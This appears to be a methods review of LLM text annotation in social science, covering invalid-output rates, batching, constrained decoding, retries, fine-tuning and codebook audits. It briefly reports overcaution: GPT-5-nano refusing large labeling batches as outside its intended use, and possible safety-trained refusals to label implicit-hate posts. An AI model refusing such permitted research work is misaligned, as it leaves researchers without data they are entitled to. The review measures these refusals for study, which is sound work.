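A larger set of models failed much more often in a September 2026 test, which also used one text per prompt. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* tested 19 general-purpose models on 7,977 texts from 18 of the tasks that Ziems and colleagues used in 2023. The newest models tested included Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but their developers have since released newer ones.

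The published counts add up to 3,148 invalid answers, or 2.1% of the total. That is more than 30 times the rate in Hilbig's benchmark, but two tasks account for most of the invalid answers. One task, identifying which of six kinds of implicit hate a post contains, produced three quarters of them. The other, matching fictional characters to stock types, has 114 options. On the remaining 16 tasks, only about 0.3% of answers were invalid.

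| Model | Implicit hate (498 texts) | Character types (114 texts) | Other 16 tasks (7,365 texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 266 | 93 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 19 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89 | 10 | 213 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 121 | 10 | 27 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 368 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 160 | 49 | 8 |

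*Number of invalid answers for nine of the 19 models. The last column is computed from the published counts, which leave out blank replies.*

Gemma 4 31B is the only model in this table that Hilbig also ran on a laptop. On the 16 ordinary tasks, it gave 8 invalid answers, while Fable 5.1, which cost more than 140 times as much to run, gave 213. Fable's failures were spread over many tasks. In one task, on features of Indian English, it failed on 45 of the 266 texts. Hilbig doesn't explain these failures, but they can't come from a general weakness of strong models, because Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never failed.

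Among Anthropic's models, Sonnet gave fewer invalid answers than Haiku, and Opus gave fewer still, as we would expect if stronger models followed instructions better. But Fable 5.1 gave nearly as many as Haiku. Google's models don't fit the pattern either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro failed more often than the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash.

All six options in the implicit hate task are kinds of hate, so a model can't label a post harmless without giving an invalid answer. The study also counts refusals to discuss the post as invalid and doesn't separate the two. Safety training may therefore explain some of the differences between models, but the published counts don't show how much.

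Claude Haiku 4.5 did very badly on these two tasks, but it is reliable on a more typical one. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (Ahmed, 2026) used it to code newspaper headlines about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh. The model had to give each headline a sentiment and one of four stances, such as reassurance or blame. The prompt contained a fixed codebook and five coded examples. Of the first 324 headlines, 321 got valid labels on the first attempt and the other three on a retry.

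Haiku's failure rate was 0.9% on headlines, compared with 53% on implicit hate and 82% on character types. A prediction based only on its overall rate in the September study, 4.7%, would have been too high for headlines and far too low for the two difficult tasks.

The smallest models in the September study gave no invalid answers. They were "decision models", some with less than 1 billion parameters, whose software scores the permitted options and can return nothing else. With such software, size no longer affects compliance, but it still affects accuracy. The 0.6-billion-parameter model had a median macro-F1 of 0.36, compared with 0.67 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

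### Ten texts in one prompt

A researcher who codes one text per prompt sends the codebook with every text. Batching saves time and money by sending the codebook once for several texts, but the model then has to return several labels in the right structure.

Hilbig asked for ten labels per reply and counted three kinds of failure: replies the software couldn't parse (for instance, because a bracket was missing), replies with the wrong structure (such as nine labels for ten texts), and labels that weren't on the list.

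A missing label is worse than a misspelled one because the researcher can't tell which text the model skipped. *PromptPack* (2026) describes a system for labeling online ads, which avoids this problem by giving each ad a number that the model must copy into its answer. The software can then match labels to ads even if the reply is incomplete or out of order.

Other projects reject the whole batch if any part of the reply is invalid. In *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (2026), a study of school writing, the model coded 30 sentences per prompt. The software discarded the reply if it had the wrong number of rows, changed the order of the sentences or used even one label that wasn't on the list. A provider's filter has the same effect when it blocks one text in a batch.

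Hilbig's batching results come from two tests. The five local models coded all 34 tasks with 10 texts per prompt. The two OpenAI models coded only 10 tasks, with 10 and then 20 texts per prompt. Neither test included Claude or DeepSeek. The paper lists only the model-task combinations with unusable output for at least 5% of texts.

| Model | Tasks tested | Tasks with 5% or more unusable | Highest rate |
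|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 34 | 0 | Under 5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 34 | 0 | Under 5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 34 | 1 | 72% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 34 | 6 | 51% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 0 | Under 5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2 | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 5 | 68% |

*Results with ten texts per prompt, counted from the paper's list.*

Batching worked in most cases, with 163 of the 170 combinations of local model and task staying below 5%. A model's total size did not predict the failures. The smallest and largest local models both stayed below 5% on every task.

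Gemma 4 26B had one large failure, on requests for information from the Mexican government. Each request needs a yes-or-no answer for seven topics, so a batch of ten needs 70 answers in the right places. Qwen3 30B-A3B failed most often when sorting news stories about American protests by type, where the 51% occurred. These two were the fastest local models. Qwen is fast because it uses few of its weights at a time. Having so few active parameters may partly explain its failures, but two models are too few to establish that.

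GPT-5.5 failed most often, even though it is a stronger model than GPT-5.4 nano. It failed on 68% of the protest stories, while the cheaper nano failed on 6%. On news stories about political violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 failed on 28% and nano on 12%.

The published figures suggest that GPT-5.5 usually lost whole replies rather than single labels. If each task had 500 texts, batches of ten would produce 50 replies, each covering 2% of the texts, and batches of twenty would produce 25 replies, each covering 4%. All seven OpenAI failure rates listed for batches of ten are multiples of 2%, and all eight for batches of twenty are multiples of 4%. The 68% rate would then mean that 34 of 50 replies were lost. Qwen's 51% doesn't fit this pattern, so at least some of its failures probably affected single texts.

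Hilbig doesn't investigate the cause, but it may be a limit on the length of the reply. With one text per prompt, the OpenAI models were allowed 2,000 tokens for both their hidden reasoning and the answer. If the same limit applied to batches, GPT-5.5 could have used it up before finishing the labels. This would explain why failures rose with batches of twenty on political ads (from 26% to 48%) and on incivility in tweets by members of Congress (from 10% to 16%), but not why they fell on the protest stories (from 68% to 40%).

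GPT-5.5 performed the tasks well when each prompt contained one text. OpenAI's Batch API queues requests at a lower price but keeps each text in its own prompt. Hilbig sent 7,605 texts from 16 tasks through this service and had no errors. The similar names can lead researchers to confuse the Batch API with batching several texts in one prompt, but only the latter carries the risk described here.

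These problems are easy to miss in averages. With failures counted as errors, batching changed the local models' mean F1 by between −0.025 and +0.010. Qwen3 30B-A3B's six listed failures add only about 4 percentage points to its average failure rate over 34 tasks. But a researcher who used that model to code protest stories in batches would lose half the data.

Batching also sped up the local models only modestly, making them 1.23 to 1.86 times as fast. It helped less when the codebook was long, as it was for the protest stories and the Mexican requests.

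A batch can also fail without breaking any rule. If the model skips one text and labels another twice, the reply still has ten valid labels, but some belong to the wrong texts. This would lower accuracy without changing the failure rate. Average F1 on usable outputs fell by at most 0.023, so these errors can't have been common across the benchmark, though they could have affected particular tasks.

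### Why another study found batching safe

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues argued in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026), a month before Hilbig's paper, that coding one text at a time usually wastes money. Coding 100,000 tweets on four variables takes 400,000 prompts if each prompt asks for one variable of one tweet, but only 4,000 if each prompt asks for all four variables of 25 tweets. They estimate that this would cut the cost with a mid-priced model from about $337 to under $50.

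One study tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets about content moderation, with 1 to 1,000 tweets per prompt. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models. For six of the eight, accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt was within 2 percentage points of accuracy with one. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy never fell by more than 1.1 points, even with 1,000 tweets per prompt.

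The two exceptions were the OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. With 250 or more tweets per prompt, they lost 27 to 36 points of accuracy, and many of their replies couldn't be parsed. No other model had more than 1.5% parse failures at any batch size. GPT-5-nano began to get worse at five tweets per prompt. It also sometimes refused large batches as outside its intended use, so Pipal and colleagues added an instruction to comply, and its published results come from that revised prompt.

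The largest batches had 1,000 tweets per prompt, so each model needed only eight replies to code all four variables. Losing one reply could mean losing an entire variable.

Another test varied how many variables a model coded for each tweet. With ten variables at once, seven of the eight models stayed within 2.2 points of their accuracy with one. With 25 variables, those seven lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points, and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. A prompt of the same length with only four variables and some background text caused no such loss, so the loss came from the extra variables rather than the extra words.

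The two studies agree where their material overlaps. Two of Hilbig's tasks use tweets from the same earlier content moderation project as the other study. On both tasks, with ten tweets per prompt, less than 5% of each of the five local models' output was unusable. The disagreement therefore comes from Hilbig's other tasks and from the models.

Pipal and colleagues chose material that makes batching easy. Tweets are short, each variable had two to six categories, and the prompt in the batching tests included two coded examples for every category. The model only had to return a list of labels in order. Pipal and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to longer documents or more complex tasks. Hilbig's results seem to support this warning, since the worst came from long codebooks and from a task with seven answers per text.

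But longer and harder material can't explain all the failures. GPT-5.5 failed on 10% of the tweets by members of Congress, a task with short texts and a yes-or-no question. The choice of model must matter too, and the two studies' batching tests share no models. OpenAI's models did worst in one study and had the most frequent large failures in the other. Running GPT-5.5 on Pipal and colleagues' prompts would show whether the model or the prompts caused the failures.

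How much money batching saves depends on the failure rate. Suppose batching cuts the cost by 80%, and the researcher recodes every failed text individually. If 1.5% of texts fail, the total is about 22% of the cost of coding them all individually. If 68% fail, it is 88%, and the small saving hardly justifies the extra work.

### Small open models or frontier models?

Compliance with instructions is no longer a strong reason to prefer a frontier model, at least when each prompt contains one text and the label set is ordinary. The choice now depends on replication, privacy, cost and accuracy on difficult tasks.

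*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) advises researchers to start with small, open models, mainly to make replication easier. To check a finding that depends on a model's labels, other researchers must be able to repeat the labeling, which is easier if they can download the same weights and run them on ordinary hardware. An open model also lets researchers control where they store their texts, which the law may require for confidential interviews or medical records.

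Stoltz and colleagues also doubt that a high score on a public benchmark is a good reason to choose a model. Developers can select the benchmarks and competitors that make their own model look best, and the test questions may have leaked into its training data. Stoltz and colleagues see little reason to start with the most powerful model, because researchers have to validate the labels for their own task anyway. Researchers need this validation even if their results replicate, because a frozen model will make the same mistakes each time.

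Small models can be accurate enough on simple tasks. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 models the same yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each study. The seven open models had 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the six commercial ones included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. All but one older, weaker model agreed with trained human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other. Three of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so at least two of those reached this level of agreement.

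The case for frontier models is strongest when the coding is complicated. Hilbig sorted the 34 tasks by prompt length and the number of labels in use. On the simplest tasks, the best commercial model and the best local model had almost the same F1 (0.740 and 0.735). On the most complex, the commercial model scored 0.605 and the local model 0.555. The comparison slightly favors local models because it takes the best of five local models and the best of four commercial ones.

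The September study found larger gaps on some tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.83 at judging the political leaning of news articles, and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.65. But Gemma did slightly better on a similar-sounding task, judging the leaning of sentences from political books.

Frontier models also vary widely in price. In the September study, coding 1,000 texts cost about 6 cents with Gemma 4 31B rented from hosting companies, 86 cents with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and $7.90 with Claude Fable 5.1. In Hilbig's benchmark, GPT-5.4 nano coded all 16,425 texts for about $4, compared with $71 for GPT-5.5, and its F1 was only 0.028 lower. For many projects, a cheap commercial model may be the sensible alternative to a local one.

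Running a model on a laptop avoids these fees but can take days. Gemma 4 31B needed about 29 minutes for 500 texts, so 100,000 texts would take around four days. Gemma 4 26B would finish in about one day, with slightly lower accuracy.

Hilbig recommends testing a cheap commercial model, a flagship and at least two local models on 100 to 300 hand-labeled texts. A sample of that size is enough to detect serious format problems when each prompt holds one text. If all 300 of a model's outputs are usable, its true failure rate is probably below 1%.

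The same sample is much less informative about batches. With ten texts per prompt, 300 texts produce only 30 replies. If whole replies tend to fail together, 30 replies without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. Researchers who plan to use batches need to test the format on more texts. The extra testing takes little work, because checking whether a reply has ten permitted labels doesn't require human coding.

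## Which remedies reduce failures, and what do they cost?

A researcher whose model returns unusable outputs can reword the prompt, block invalid tokens, ask again, loosen the parser or train the model on coded examples. Most of these remedies raise compliance, but they less reliably increase the number of correct labels, and some reduce it.

### Rewording the prompt

Atreja and colleagues measured the effect of each prompt feature, averaged over the others.

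| Change to the prompt | Task | Falcon-7B | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add definitions | Rumor stance | 46% → 43% | 91% → 81% | 100% → 100% |
| Add definitions | News frames | 65% → 38% | 40% → 1% | 90% → 99% |
| Ask for an explanation | Sentiment | 59% → 65% | 78% → 92% | 100% → 98% |
| Ask for an explanation | Rumor stance | 34% → 55% | 85% → 86% | 100% → 100% |
| Ask for an explanation | News frames | 39% → 64% | 20% → 21% | 93% → 96% |
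| Shorten the prompt | Sentiment | 64% → 61% | 96% → 74% | 100% → 98% |
| Shorten the prompt | Rumor stance | 42% → 46% | 74% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Shorten the prompt | News frames | 51% → 52% | 26% → 15% | 94% → 95% |

*Compliance without the change → with it. The table omits toxicity, where no change moved compliance by more than 1.5 points.*

On news frames, with definitions in the prompt, the share of headlines that Falcon-7B coded correctly fell from about 25% to 14%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 48% to 67%, counting unusable outputs as errors. Atreja and colleagues think that several definitions at once make the instructions harder to follow. The prompts with definitions also included a reminder to follow instructions, which may explain some of GPT-3.5's gain, but Falcon-7B did worse despite the same reminder. Definitions also made the prompts 92% longer on average, and the researcher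 pays for the extra words with every text.

Models from 2026 show a similar split by size, though in accuracy rather than compliance. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) coded messages from economics experiments with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano and the 397- and 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 models. Their prompts ranged from one-line category descriptions to full codebooks of 1,000 to 1,500 words. The two larger models made better use of the extra detail, which did not significantly help the smaller two and sometimes lowered their accuracy. Changes that added no information, such as replacing bullet lists with prose, sometimes affected the Qwen models, but in no consistent direction.

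Asking for an explanation raised Falcon-7B's compliance by 21 points, more than any other change in the table. A model that has to explain its answer is more likely to name the class. For one pair of tweets, Falcon-7B returned only "(0.5)" when it wasn't asked for an explanation. When it was asked, it wrote that the probability of the "support" class was 0.5, which is easier to read but still breaks the rule that the scores must sum to 1. Falcon-7B's accuracy on stance stayed at 7%, so the extra compliance added only about 1.5 points of correct labels.

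GPT-3.5 hardly needed help with compliance, but asking it for explanations changed its labels. It coded 20% of movie reviews as neutral without an explanation and 54% with one, and its accuracy fell from 46% to 36%. Crowdworkers had coded 18% as neutral. The cause of the change is unknown. The parser discarded everything after the word "explanation", so the label probably came first in most outputs. If so, the request alone changed the labels, and asking for the label first won't prevent this.

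Requesting an explanation adds only 10% to the prompt, but the explanation itself can be expensive. *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (Glenn and Samuel, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash prices, at which an output token costs about eight times as much as an input token. A 50-token explanation therefore costs about as much as 400 prompt tokens.

With shorter prompts, PaLM 2's compliance rose by 23 percentage points on the stance task and fell by 22 on the sentiment task. Brevity doesn't explain the whole gain on stance, because the concise prompts that should have contained definitions had none. If PaLM 2 complied equally often with all the concise stance prompts, the published averages imply compliance rates of about 64% for standard prompts with definitions, 85% for standard prompts without them, and 97% for concise prompts. Brevity would then account for a little over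 half of the gain, and the missing definitions for the rest.

*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Törnberg, 2024) recommends adding an "I don't know" option, so that a model that would otherwise hedge or ask for more input has a permitted way to do so. This might have reduced the failures on the implicit hate task, where every option was a kind of hate. But a text labeled "I don't know" is still uncoded, so the option can raise the compliance rate without giving the researcher any more data.

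### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding changes the probabilities instead of the prompt. Before choosing each token, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and divides the others by their sum:

new P(token) = P(token) / total P of all permitted tokens

Suppose each of the four permitted stance labels is a single token and a model puts 0.75 of its probability on other text, such as the start of a refusal. The labels share the remaining 0.25.

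| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| support | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| deny | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| query | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| comment | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Any other text | 0.75 | 0 |

The output is now certain to be a valid label. Software that takes the most probable token returns "support" with a probability of 0.40, which looks like a moderate preference even though the model had put three quarters of its probability on not giving a label. A second tweet, for which the model gave the four labels 0.40, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.32 from the start, would produce the same result.

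The two tweets differ in the sum of the permitted probabilities, which is 0.25 for the first and 1 for the second. A researcher who runs the model locally can save this sum for each text and read the texts where it is low. Commercial services often don't allow this. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* used 19, and none returned usable token probabilities.

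The same study restricted a weak model, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model without instruction tuning, to the letters of the listed options. Every answer was valid, but the model chose the first option 49% of the time, although that option was correct in only 30% of cases.

Labels of several tokens create another problem, because the software blocks tokens one step at a time. Take the frames "Gun rights", "Gun control" and "Mental health". Suppose the model gives "Gun" a probability of 0.5 and "Mental" 0.3. After "Gun", it gives 0.90 to "violence", which the software blocks, 0.06 to "rights" and 0.04 to "control". After "Mental", it always continues with "health". "Mental health" then has a probability of 0.30, ten times the 0.03 for "Gun rights". But software that takes the most probable permitted token at each step starts with "Gun", cannot go back, and returns "Gun rights".

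Scoring complete labels avoids this, and so does giving each option a letter. But there are only 26 letters, so the 0.6-billion-parameter model could not do the task with 114 character types.

### What the constraint does to accuracy

If each label is one token and the software always picks the most probable token, constrained decoding can't change an answer that was already valid. It divides the probabilities of the permitted labels by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from outputs that would have been invalid. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, a review of 28 papers, report that Zhou and colleagues tested the restriction on science questions and found that it added 1.88 percentage points of accuracy, all from outputs that had been invalid.

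Constrained decoding can therefore help a lot with models that often give labels outside the list, but only a little with those that rarely do. Glenn and Samuel tested Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a 16-gigabyte graphics card, on database queries. When the model sorted car owners' complaints into 24 categories, constrained decoding raised quality by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. On two tasks with five categories, the gains were 0.05 and 0.04.

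Gemini 3.8 Flash had less room to improve. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* reran it on all 18 tasks with a JSON schema that listed the permitted answers. The median macro-F1 rose only slightly, from 0.669 to 0.676. Invalid answers fell from 24 to 1 on implicit hate and from 8 to 1 on character types, but rose from 2 to 14 across the other 16 tasks. According to the study, some of the provider's responses fell back to unconstrained text. Researchers who use such a schema should still check every label against the list.

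On character types, the schema also changed some answers that were already valid. It raised the number of correct labels from 35 to 47 out of 113, and at most 8 of those 12 additional correct labels could have come from fixing invalid answers.

Tests on tasks other than text annotation show that small models can produce perfectly formatted outputs with bad content. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting the items from a receipt. Without constrained decoding, 79% to 100% of outputs fit the required structure, depending on the model. With it, all outputs did. Accuracy usually rose too, and for Llama-3.2-1B it went from 0.77 to 0.99. But Qwen3-0.6B still made one function call where the task needed two, because the schema allowed only one, and Llama-3.2-1B wrote an email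 whose body contained only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found that constraints can also make answers worse. Three models below 2 billion parameters solved short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects, returning only the answer in JSON. Enforcing the schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. Valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The two Qwen models became less accurate, while SmolLM2, which had often failed to produce valid JSON without enforcement, became more accurate.

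Ray also had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid with or without the constraint, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting, such as 180 minutes instead of 30. The drop is surprising because blocking invalid tokens shouldn't change an output that is already valid. The enforced grammar may have been stricter than the validity check, for instance about spacing or field order, and so may have steered the model away from its usual way of writing the entry.

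Ray recommends letting the model reason freely and applying the constraint only to the final answer. This should help most where coding takes several steps, such as checking a text against a list of conditions. But it costs as much as asking for an explanation and may change the labels, as explanations did with GPT-3.5, so the researcher has to validate them again.

How much time constrained decoding adds depends on the software. In Chavan's comparison of two programs, XGrammar prepared each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and typically slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds per schema on average and slowed four of the five models by 9% to 13%. The preparation time hardly matters in annotation, because one schema serves the whole collection. But *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), which tested models on math problems, found that constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2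 times as long as an optimized prompt. Researchers can estimate the slowdown for their own setup by timing a run on a hundred texts.

Researchers can also use a decision model, which has the constraint built in. Jev, a commercial decision model from September 2026, coded all 7,977 texts in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* for 21 cents. Its macro-F1 was a median of 11.6 points below the best language model's on each task. Sending only the texts on which Jev's confidence was lower to Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 56% as much as using Gemini for every text, with a median accuracy of 0.674 compared with 0.678.

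### Asking again

The simplest response to an invalid output is to submit the text again. If each attempt failed independently with probability f, up to three attempts per text would leave f³ of the texts uncoded. At Falcon-7B's failure rate of 56% on rumor stance, that would be 17%, and the process would use about 1.9 prompts per text.

Actual retries will probably do worse, because the same texts tend to fail again. A model that always picks the most probable token will usually repeat its first output. Adding randomness may not help much either. When Chavan sampled small models three times at each of three levels of randomness, the format failures persisted.

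Retrying with a changed prompt is more likely to work than repeating the same one, but the model then labels some texts under different instructions, which can change the labels. Retries are best suited to rare accidents, like Claude Haiku 4.5's three failures on the measles headlines. They don't correct labels that are valid but wrong, because the parser accepts them.

### Reading the output more generously

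A looser parser costs almost nothing, because researchers can apply it to saved outputs without rerunning the model. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, none of GPT-4o's outputs under one prompt counted as valid JSON, because the model wrapped each answer in the marks that chat programs use to display code. A fallback parser recovered the answers, and GPT-4o's accuracy was 95.7%.

Researchers can usually safely ignore such wrappers, capital letters and stray punctuation, because they don't affect which label the model gave. They can also add a rule for a known spelling variant, such as "guerrilla" with two Rs. Searching for a label anywhere in the output is riskier, for the reasons given earlier.

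### Training on coded examples

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on texts paired with their human labels. Each training output is one permitted label followed by the token that ends the output, so the model becomes more likely to give a permitted label and then stop. In principle, this reduces invented labels, double labels and unwanted explanations.

Halterman and Keith fine-tuned open models on their three codebooks and improved performance by up to 55%. They used parameter-efficient methods, which need less computing power because they train only a small number of weights. Some of the gain on party manifestos could come from fewer invented labels. On the other two codebooks, where Mistral-7B already complied almost perfectly, nearly all of any gain must come from better choices among the valid labels.

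The main cost is human coding. Halterman and Keith had between 4,710 and 20,978 training texts per codebook. Törnberg suggests that 50 to 100 examples can be enough for excellent results with an open model, but gives no figures to support this. The researcher also needs a separate set of coded texts for validation, and may have to retrain the model if the codebook changes.

Fine-tuning makes valid labels more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Zhou and colleagues adapted their model to the science questions, and it still gave some invalid answers. A conventional classifier always gives a valid label because it can only output one of the categories. Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, RoBERTa-large, for their 2023 study. It still outscored the best zero-shot model of 2026 on 9 of 17 tasks, according to *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*.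 This older method may be the better choice for a researcher who already has thousands of coded texts.

### What a methods section should report

Törnberg asks researchers to publish the codebook with the exact prompt, use a fixed version of the model, and report every setting, including defaults. Researchers should validate after the prompt is final, because a prompt adjusted to fit the validation texts will look more accurate than it is. Törnberg sets a practical minimum of 20 to 30 validation texts per category and suggests running paraphrases of the prompt on some texts to see whether the labels change.

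Tang and Zheng also want researchers to report the date of the run and any prompts or thresholds they chose after seeing the test results. In at least 7 of the 27 papers they assessed, researchers had made such choices after evaluation, and 12 papers gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results.

Neither checklist asks how many outputs were unusable. The evidence on remedies suggests reporting five more things:

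- the compliance rate on the first attempt, with a count of each type of failure;
- the parsing rule, preferably with the raw outputs so that others can apply their own;
- the number of retries, and whether the prompt, settings or model changed between attempts;
- any constraint on the output, along with the compliance rate on a few hundred texts without it, because the constrained rate can't show whether the model would have answered;
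- the number of texts that never got a label, and what the researcher did with them.

Researchers can report their setup and failures in a few sentences. They might write that they coded 5,000 tweets on May 3, 2026 with a 4-bit version of Gemma 4 31B, without constraining the output and always taking the most probable token. In this example, 4,930 outputs (98.6%) exactly matched a label on the list. The other 70 consisted of 41 labels not on the list, 18 refusals and 11 empty replies. One retry with a shorter prompt produced labels for 37 of these tweets, and two students coded the remaining 33 by hand.

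## Does a valid label mean the codebook was followed?

When 98.6% of a model's outputs exactly match a permitted label, a researcher still doesn't know whether the model used the codebook's definitions. Halterman and Keith read 24 of Mistral-7B's outputs on political violence and found no invalid labels, but they attributed half of the outputs to mistakes in meaning or reasoning.

Some of Mistral-7B's errors suggest that it matched words instead of applying definitions. It chose RALLY for an article about an American protest that had the word "rally" in its first sentence, although the event fit the codebook's definition of a demonstration. For a manifesto sentence in favor of more education funding, it put WELFARE_POSITIVE first, although the entry for that category contains the rule "This category excludes education."

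To test whether a model follows the codebook, researchers change the codebook, keep the texts the same, and check whether the answers change as they should. Checking answers against the original codebook isn't enough, because a model that relies only on category names can score well when names and definitions agree, as they usually do, and a model that uses the definitions can still misapply them.

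### Four changes to a codebook

| Change | What a model that follows the definitions should return |
|---|---|
| Replace the label names with neutral codes such as LABEL_1 | The code attached to the matching definition |
| Swap the names, so that each definition gets another category's name | The name now attached to the matching definition |
| Reverse or shuffle the entries | The same label as before |
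| Add a rule that excludes certain texts from a category | A different label for those texts only |

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a label swap in PLOVER, a scheme with 15 main categories for what one political actor does to another. One text reports that Salaheddine Sidhoum, an Algerian human rights activist, staged a hunger strike in prison to protest abuses by the security forces. The usual label is PROTEST. In the swapped codebook, the definition of protest is labelled MOBILIZE, which normally means military or police moves short of force. The definition still fits the hunger strike, so the correct answer is now MOBILIZE. A model that answers PROTEST has returned a valid label, because PROTEST is still on the list, but it has relied on the label's usual meaning instead of the codebook's definition.

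For the exclusion test, Halterman and Keith added a rule to a category's entry that it "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant", and added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the text. The model coded each text four times, once for each combination of the rule and the sentence being present or absent. It should drop the label only when both are present. A model that never used the rule would still be right in three of the four versions, so the test requires all four answers to be correct.

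### What Halterman and Keith found

Halterman and Keith ran these tests on the political violence codebook. All their models except OLMo-7B could do simple lookups. They usually returned the right label when given its definition word for word, and they did well on the codebook's own examples. Applying the entries to new texts was harder. All four models changed some labels when the entries appeared in a different order. Only Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were included in the later tests. Both did poorly on the elephant rule and scored lower with neutral or swapped names than with the original ones.

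The drop with neutral names is the weakest of these results, because a name carries information. Even a careful human coder might do slightly worse without it, especially if the definition is only one sentence.

Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the codebook to see which ones Mistral-7B needed. Its weighted F1 was 0.29 with only the label names and 0.20 with one-sentence definitions added, so the definitions seemed to lower performance. But both prompts also lacked the final reminder to write only a label, so some of the loss may come from badly formatted answers.

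Mishra and colleagues got a different result from the same model, Mistral-7B, which apparently benefited from the codebook's definitions on one task out of three. On political violence, the full codebook raised its F1 from 0.45 to 0.55 compared with a list of names. On protests and manifestos, adding the codebook made no significant difference.

### The audit with reassigned definitions

A low score on a swapped codebook doesn't show what the model did instead of following the new definitions. In an audit from November 2026, Mishra and colleagues sorted the answers into four groups: those that matched the new definition, kept the original label, matched neither, or were invalid.

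Mistral-7B coded 1,000 texts per dataset under each of ten random rearrangements of the dataset's codebook. In each rearrangement, every definition moved to another category's name, along with its clarifications and examples.

| Outcome | Protests (8 labels) | Political violence (12 labels) | Manifestos (49 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the new definition | 10.8% | 12.9% | 3.2% |
| Kept the original label | 55.8% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
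| Gave another permitted label | 32.4% | 65.3% | 57.9% |
| Invalid output | 1.1% | 0.9% | 8.6% |

*Means over ten rearrangements.*

A compliance check alone would have passed 91% to 99% of these outputs. But on the protest dataset, Mistral-7B matched the new definition slightly less often than the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight labels at random. On the other two datasets, it did only a little better than chance.

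The rates look somewhat less bad when compared with what the model could have achieved. To match the new definition, the model also has to understand the text, which it often fails to do. With the ordinary codebook, its F1 was 0.64 on protests, 0.55 on political violence and 0.42 on manifestos. A model of the same ability that followed every definition would therefore have scored roughly 40% to 65% in the first row.

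The definitions had some effect on Mistral-7B's answers. If they had none, the model would have kept the original label about as often as it normally codes correctly, which is around half the time for political violence. It kept that label in only 21% of cases, and about two thirds of its answers matched neither the old label nor the new one. The rearranged entries seem to have disrupted its coding without steering it to the new labels. On protests, where the label names are everyday words such as "rally" and "march", it kept the original label nearly as often as it normally codes correctly.

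### Training on the old labels

Fine-tuning on coded texts makes a model more accurate, and a researcher might expect the model to follow the codebook better too. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of the three datasets and repeated the audit. Accuracy with the ordinary codebook rose in all six cases.

| Model | Dataset | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label |
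|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Protests | −3.9 | +10.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Political violence | −0.2 | +29.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Manifestos | −0.1 | +7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Protests | −3.0 | +9.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Political violence | +1.2 | +19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Manifestos | +2.0 | +4.6 |

*Change after fine-tuning, in percentage points, with definitions reassigned.*

Fine-tuning made both models more likely to keep using the original labels. It clearly increased adherence to the new definitions only for Llama on manifestos, and by just 2 points. This is probably because names and definitions always agree in the training data, so a model can learn to predict the label from the text alone and gains little from using the definition. A researcher who later edits the codebook may therefore keep getting labels based on the old version.

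Coded examples in the prompt have a similar effect. Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the 20 coded reports most similar to each political violence report it had to code. Its F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.77, but a simple vote among the labels of those 20 reports, without a language model, scored 0.76. Most of the gain came from the labels of similar reports, so the gain is little evidence of how well the model used the codebook.

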